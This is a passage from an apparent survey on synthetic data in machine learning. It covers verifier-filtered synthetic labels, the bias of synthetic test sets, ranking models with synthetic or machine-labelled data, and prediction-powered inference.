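Sheen and Zhou proved that the excess risk has this form, up to constants, when τ is larger than both δ and the generator's typical prediction error and the verifier accepts enough labels. For d = 20 and n = 2,000, the generator's excess risk is about 0.01. With τ = 1, δ = 0.2 and m = 100,000, the verifier accepts about 16,000 labels and the excess risk falls to about 0.00002.

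Reaching that accuracy with real labels would take about a million of them. The improvement is so large because this verifier compares labels with the true average and accepts only those that differ from it by at most 0.2, while real labels differ from it by about 1 on average. Such a precise verifier is realistic for tasks like computing eigenvalues, where a program can calculate the exact answer. If the verifier relies on a noisy human label for each input, training on the human labels directly would often be simpler.

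### When a stricter filter does not help

The generator has to add enough noise for the filter to work. If τ is much smaller than both δ and the generator's errors, the verifier accepts labels only at inputs where the generator was already nearly right. The new model then mostly learns to repeat the old predictions, and its excess risk stays on the order of d/n. Too much noise also hurts, because fewer labels pass the filter. For language models, Sheen and Zhou compare τ to the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary.

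A filter can be too strict if fine-tuning updates only some of the coefficients. Errors in the frozen coefficients then act like label noise that the filter cannot remove, and a stricter filter leaves fewer examples to average that noise out. If fine-tuning updates s of the d coefficients, the error from this noise and the added noise is lowest when δ is on the order of √((d − s)/n), which is about 0.07 when 10 of the 20 coefficients are frozen and n = 2,000.

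Sheen and Zhou also tested filtering on real sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity from 0 to 5. They fitted a linear model with 762 features to 2,048 pairs and used it to generate 32,000 scores for other pairs. A generated score passed the filter if it was close enough to the human one. Test error was lowest at an intermediate threshold, whether the new fit updated all the coefficients or half of them. When they kept the number of accepted scores fixed, a tight threshold with an intermediate amount of noise worked best. This suggests that strict filtering had done harm mainly by leaving too few examples, although noise in the human scores may also have contributed.

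An exact verifier can also stop the buildup of errors that replacement otherwise causes over repeated rounds. Sheen and Zhou proved that the remaining initial squared error shrinks by a factor of at least 9/(2(δ/τ)⁴) per round when each new model trains only on accepted labels from the previous one and all coefficients are updated. For δ/τ = 0.2, this factor is more than 2,800. New sampling errors keep the total error above zero, but they stay bounded over any number of rounds. The theorem requires a small δ/τ, many accepted examples and a generator that is reasonably accurate at the start.

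### A verifier with errors of its own

If the verifier is wrong, repeated filtering causes the model to reproduce the verifier's errors. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analysed a verifier that has its own regression coefficients and accepts labels close to the values those coefficients predict. One round of filtering reduces the variance of the model's new coefficients but biases them. Over many rounds, the model's coefficients converge to the verifier's. A stricter filter changes only how fast this happens.

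Suppose the true coefficient is 1.0 and the verifier's is 1.2. As a model moves to the verifier's coefficient, its squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04 if it starts at 1.5, but rises from 0.01 to 0.04 if it starts at 1.1. A model that passes close to the true value on the way can improve at first and then get worse.

Yi and colleagues found that a verifier helped greatly when the generator started out much worse than it could be. They trained a variational autoencoder on 500 images of handwritten digits and retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degraded badly without a verifier, but with one they became sharper and looked similar to those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images.

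A verifier's usefulness depends on both its accuracy and whether it makes the same errors as the generator. The table shows this for a generator that gets 30% of yes-or-no labels wrong and a verifier that accepts a label when it would have given the same one.

| Verifier | φ | ψ | Wrong labels after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, errors independent of the generator's | 0.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
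| 70% accurate, errors independent of the generator's | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16% |
| 80% accurate, wrong only where the generator is wrong | 1 | 0.67 | 22% |
| Copy of the generator | 1 | 1 | 30% |

A less accurate verifier with independent errors beats a more accurate one that shares the generator's errors. The problem is also worse than the 22% in the third row suggests, because all of those errors fall on inputs where the generator and the verifier are both wrong, and every accepted label for those inputs is wrong. A flexible classifier would learn these mistakes, and more filtered data would only reinforce them.

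Using the latest model as the verifier would be especially harmful in the setting that Amin and colleagues studied, because the verifier would reject every label that contradicts the model, and only those labels are certain to be real.

Feng and colleagues found that a stronger model can be a poor verifier of synthetic data. They fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with human summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. Using Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, to select training data from the output worked about as well as selecting at random. Selecting the summaries to which Llama-2 assigned the highest probability worked better, and models trained on those summaries outperformed the fine-tuned Llama-2.

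This does not mean that Llama-2 could recognize its own errors. Feng and colleagues note that the selected examples came from many articles that Llama-2 had not seen in training, and suggest that the selection favoured examples that are easy to learn from. In the eigenvalue task, where the model chose only among answers for the same matrix, its preferences did not improve accuracy.

The best selection method kept the generated summaries closest to the human ones. Training on the closest eighth beat training on all the human summaries, but choosing that eighth required a human summary for every article. Estimating φ and ψ on a sample before training requires fewer human labels. In all three of their settings, Feng and colleagues found that verifiers with a higher limit 1/(1 + ψ/φ) generally led to better models.

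## Can synthetic data be trusted to test and compare predictors?

Synthetic examples can also serve as a test set, which is appealing when real labelled data are scarce or confidential. They can be used to estimate how often a predictor will be wrong on real data, which requires its error rates on synthetic and real data to be close. They can also be used to choose the best of several predictors, which only requires that the predictors rank in the same order on both.

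The bias of a synthetic test set for a predictor f is

b(f) = R_Q(f) − R_P(f)

The total variation bound limits the gap between a classifier's error rates on real and synthetic data, but adding synthetic examples does not change that gap. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of real examples and 15% of synthetic ones. In the table, the typical error is the root mean square distance between the estimated error rate and the true value of 20%.

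| Test set | Typical 95% interval | Typical error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real examples | 12% to 28% | 4.0 |
| 100 synthetic examples | 8% to 22% | 6.1 |
| 10,000 synthetic examples | 14.3% to 15.7% | 5.0 |

The largest test set gives the narrowest interval, but it excludes the true error. An estimate from 64 real examples would also typically be off by 5.0 points, so even unlimited synthetic data are only as useful here as 64 real examples. If the bias were one point instead of five, they would be as useful as 1,600 real examples.

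Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this bias. The review *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes research in which standard methods gave severely miscalibrated intervals on synthetic data. These methods treat the generator's distribution as the real one, although it is only an estimate.

### Rare subgroups

A five-point bias may be acceptable if the alternative is a dozen real examples. Fairness audits, which check whether a predictor works equally well for different groups of people, often face this choice. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) trained a generator on the real test set, then produced a large synthetic test set for each small group. On five medical and financial datasets, they compared the results with the predictor's accuracy on a much larger real sample. For groups defined by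 two characteristics, such as young women, the synthetic estimates were off by 11.9 percentage points on average, compared with 20.3 for the original test set.

A generator can improve on the data it learned from by applying patterns from the whole dataset to the small group. This reduces random variation but introduces bias if the group differs from the rest. An error of 11.9 points is still too large to detect most differences between groups. To show how uncertain the estimates were, van Breugel and colleagues trained several generators and measured how much the results varied, but this method cannot reveal a bias that all the generators share.

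They also used the generator to predict how models trained on American cancer patients would perform on British ones. They took the distribution of some patient characteristics from the British data and generated the remaining variables. The resulting performance estimates were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 for estimates from the American test set, and they ranked the models correctly. The method requires the relationships between the variables to be similar in both countries.

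Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to medical images in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, auditing a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest scans. They compared a synthetic test set with a small real one of 16,761 image slices, judging both against a reference set of 71,037 real slices. The synthetic set ranked ten groups, defined by sex and age, in the same order as the reference on two measures of performance. In the groups with the fewest real images, the synthetic set's bias was several times smaller than the error of the small real set. In the larger groups, the small real set was more accurate.

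This comparison favoured the synthetic data. The generator had trained on 62,829 slices, nearly four times as many as the small test set contained, so someone with only that test set could not have built it. Those slices came from about two thirds of the patients whose scans the researchers later divided between the reference and the small test set, so the generator had probably trained on scans from most of the patients in the reference. The synthetic images expressed age poorly, since a separate classifier recognized the intended age group, out of five, in only 37% of them.

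In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026), synthetic chest X-rays also reduced the estimation error for rare combinations of age, sex and race.

### Does training on synthetic data preserve the order of two model classes?

An organization that cannot release its real data may still want outsiders to find out which type of model works best. The outsiders could train candidate models on synthetic data, and the organization could test them on real data. Xu and colleagues asked when this would rank two model classes in the same order as training on real data would.

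Suppose class 2 is better than class 1 when both learn from unlimited real data. Write f_P1 and f_P2 for the resulting predictors, and f_Q1 and f_Q2 for those from unlimited synthetic data. The real risk of f_Q2 is the real risk of f_P2 plus the mismatch floor of class 2. If that floor is smaller than the gap between the two classes, then

R_P(f_Q2) < R_P(f_P1) ≤ R_P(f_Q1)

The second step holds because f_P1 has the lowest real risk in class 1. Only the floor of the better class matters, since mismatch cannot lower the other class's risk. For example, if the real risks are 0.20 and 0.12, a floor of 0.05 raises the lower one to 0.17, and the order stays the same.

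A larger floor can reverse the order. In an example adapted from Xu and colleagues, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and its label is positive exactly when x is positive. Positive inputs make up 90% of the real data but 10% of the synthetic data. Each rule predicts "positive" when x is farther from zero than a cutoff. A flexible class allows any cutoff from 0 to 1/2, and a restricted class allows only those from 1/4 to 1/3.

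| Model class | Real error after real training | Real error after synthetic training |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 10% | 50% |
| Restricted | 30% | 37% |

The flexible class can fit the real data better, but the synthetic data can also mislead it further.

To turn this into a condition on the distributions, Xu and colleagues measured how often the density ratio r(x) takes extreme values. P and Q have (V, d)-fidelity if, for every C of at least 1,

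P(r(x) ≥ C) ≤ V/C^d and Q(r(x) ≤ 1/C) ≤ V/C^d

A larger d means extreme ratios are rarer. Suppose the real inputs have density 2x between 0 and 1, and the synthetic inputs have density 2 − 2x. The average of r² under Q is infinite, but the condition holds with V = 2 and d = 1.

Their Theorem 5 guarantees the right order if

Φ₁ − K · Φ₂^a ≥ 4K · e^a + 4e, with a = d²/(d + 1)²

Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the excess risks of f_P1 and f_P2, and e is still the root mean square error of the synthetic label probabilities on real inputs. K depends only on V and d. When the real and synthetic inputs have the same distribution, a and K are both 1, and the condition becomes Φ₁ − Φ₂ ≥ 8e. The condition can therefore hold with fairly inaccurate labels if the gap between the classes is large.

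If the labels are right and the better class is well-specified, both e and Φ₂ are zero, and the order is right for any V and d. Otherwise, the condition can be very strict. For example, with V = 2 and d = 1, a is 1/4 and K is about 4.8. If Φ₁ is 0.2, Φ₂ must then be below about 0.000003, even with perfect labels. The fidelity condition also implies full coverage, so the theorem does not apply to generators without it.

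In a simulation, Xu and colleagues compared four linear classifiers that used different transformations of two inputs. Some training inputs had the real distribution, and the rest were uniform over the same range. A random forest supplied the labels. The table shows how often, in 100 repetitions, training on these data produced the same ranking of the classifiers as training on real data.

| Share with the real input distribution | Raw inputs vs added square | Raw inputs vs added cube | Correct model vs any other |
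|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 32% | 100% |
| 40% | 81% | 39% | 100% |
| 60% | 97% | 72% | 100% |
| 80% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adding a square improved the classifier more than adding a cube did, and the classifiers with and without the square stayed in the right order under more mismatch. The classifiers with and without the cube came out in the wrong order in most repetitions when 40% or less of the inputs had the real distribution. In the handwritten-digit experiment, the three networks kept their order even when the training images came from a GAN trained for only 30 passes through the data.

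### Ranking predictors on a synthetic test set

Xu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the final test uses real data. If the test set is synthetic too, the measured difference between predictors f and g is

R_Q(f) − R_Q(g) = [R_P(f) − R_P(g)] + [b(f) − b(g)]

A bias that is the same for both predictors cancels out when they are compared. Their order changes only if the difference in bias favors the worse predictor and is larger than the real gap between them.

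Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 ordinary networks on generated images. The networks came from 14 architecture families, with randomly chosen depth, width and other settings. For each generator, the networks' errors on generated and real images were strongly correlated, with the highest squared correlation (r² = 0.92) for Qwen-Image.

Even with this correlation, synthetic errors can misrank similar networks. If the real errors of the 90 networks had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, predictions based on their synthetic errors would typically miss by about 1.4 points. Such predictions can tell good networks from bad ones, but are often too imprecise to pick the best of several good ones. The wide range of architectures probably also made r² higher than it would be among close competitors. Predicting real errors from synthetic ones also requires real test results to fit the line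 that relates them.

The correlation was measured on 90 networks trained in the ordinary way, so it does not guarantee that another network will follow the same pattern. Odunlami and colleagues deliberately built a classifier to fail on real images, and it would lie far from the line. They concluded that synthetic test error is an unreliable proxy for real test error and that model selection needs real data.

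Recent benchmarks differ in how reliably synthetic data ranks models. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) tested how well four models find road debris in drone images. All four scored lower on synthetic images than on real ones, but their order was the same. The best model was clearly ahead on both kinds of image, but the test sets were too small to confirm the order of the other three.

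*SPBench* (2026) compared methods for processing seismic recordings, training and testing each method once on synthetic data and once on field data. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is the share of method pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It was 0.73 for removing random noise but only 0.24 for separating overlapping signals, where about 62% of pairs kept their order. Every method scored higher on field data in this second task, so synthetic data can rank methods wrongly even when it shifts all their scores in the same direction.

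Synthetic data probably ranks predictors more reliably when they are similar. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) tested systems that look up documents before answering a question. Synthetic questions ranked different search settings fairly well when the language model stayed the same, but they failed to rank different language models. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers suspected that the style of the questions favoured that model. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) calls this kind of advantage self-bias.

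Generated questions can also be too easy to show which models are better. In *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025), all models had nearly the same accuracy on one such set, written by GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation between model scores on this set and on a human-made test was 0.753.

### Real inputs with machine labels

If real inputs are plentiful and only labels are expensive, a model can label the test set. This removes input mismatch but leaves label mismatch, which can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a judge model answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Model A is right on all of those and another 5% of the questions, and model B is right on all of those and another 10%. Model A then agrees with the judge on 95% of the questions and model B on 90%, so model B gets the lower score even though it is more accurate.

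Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this reversal occurs whenever the evaluated models correctly answer every question that the judge does. They also had Llama 3 70B judge the ten best models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The judge answered 79% of the questions correctly, but scoring the models against its labels scrambled their order.

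A few human labels can correct the bias. In prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, n real inputs have both human and machine labels, and N others have only machine labels. Let s be 1 if the predictor is wrong according to the human label and 0 otherwise, and let s̃ be the same according to the machine label. The estimated error is

(1/N) Σ s̃ᵢ + (1/n) Σ (sⱼ − s̃ⱼ)

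The first sum runs over the inputs with only machine labels, and the second over those with both human and machine labels. On average, the first term equals E_P[s̃] and the second equals E_P[s] − E_P[s̃], so together they give E_P[s] however inaccurate the machine labels are. E_P[s] is the real risk if the human labels are right.

Suppose a classifier answers 10,000 questions, and 12% of its answers are wrong according to machine labels. On another 200 questions, 10% of its answers are wrong according to the machine labels and 18% according to human labels. Adding this 8-point difference to the original 12% gives an estimated error rate of 20%.

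The derivation requires both sums to use inputs from the same distribution. If the 10,000 questions came from a generator, the first part would equal E_Q[s̃] on average, and the correction would not remove the difference between E_Q[s̃] and E_P[s̃]. If the machine labels counted 7% of answers to the generated questions as wrong, the estimate would be 15% instead of 20%.

### How many human labels can the correction save?

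The machine labels can also add noise. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies s̃ by a constant c in both sums. The estimate remains unbiased for any fixed c, and with the best c it is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. With unlimited machine labels, its variance is

(1 − ρ²) · Var(s)/n

where ρ is the correlation between s and s̃. The number of human labels needed for a given precision therefore falls by a share ρ², a rule of thumb that *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) also gives. Suppose that in the example, the machine labels reveal half of the classifier's mistakes and wrongly count 2.5% of its right answers as mistakes. Then ρ² is 0.34, and the 200 human labels together with the 10,000 machine labels are worth about 300 human labels.

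Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method using only these scores can do better when examples are chosen at random. They also showed that ρ² is at most 1/2 when the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. Such a judge can therefore at most halve the number of human labels needed.

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly. A judge that rejects every wrong answer, but also rejects an equal number of correct ones, is right 95% of the time. Only half of its rejections are justified, and the squared correlation between its verdicts and human labels, ρ², is 0.47. A judge that accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time, but it saves no human labels. A high rate of agreement with human labels is therefore a poor guide to how many of them a judge can replace.

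In the 2024 experiments with yes-or-no verdicts, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped somewhat. The limit is higher for tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from a factor of two to eight.

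Newer judges may still save few human labels when human preferences are hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose between two chatbot answers and agreed with people 68% of the time. If both sides win equally often and the judge is equally accurate for each, ρ² is about 0.13, so the judge would save only about 13% of the human labels.

*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using machine scores to organize the sample that people label, and correcting the estimate further only if the gain is worth it. In the earlier example, the machine labels indicate a mistake on 12% of the questions. Asking people to label 24 of those questions and 176 of the rest would give practically the same precision as the best correction.
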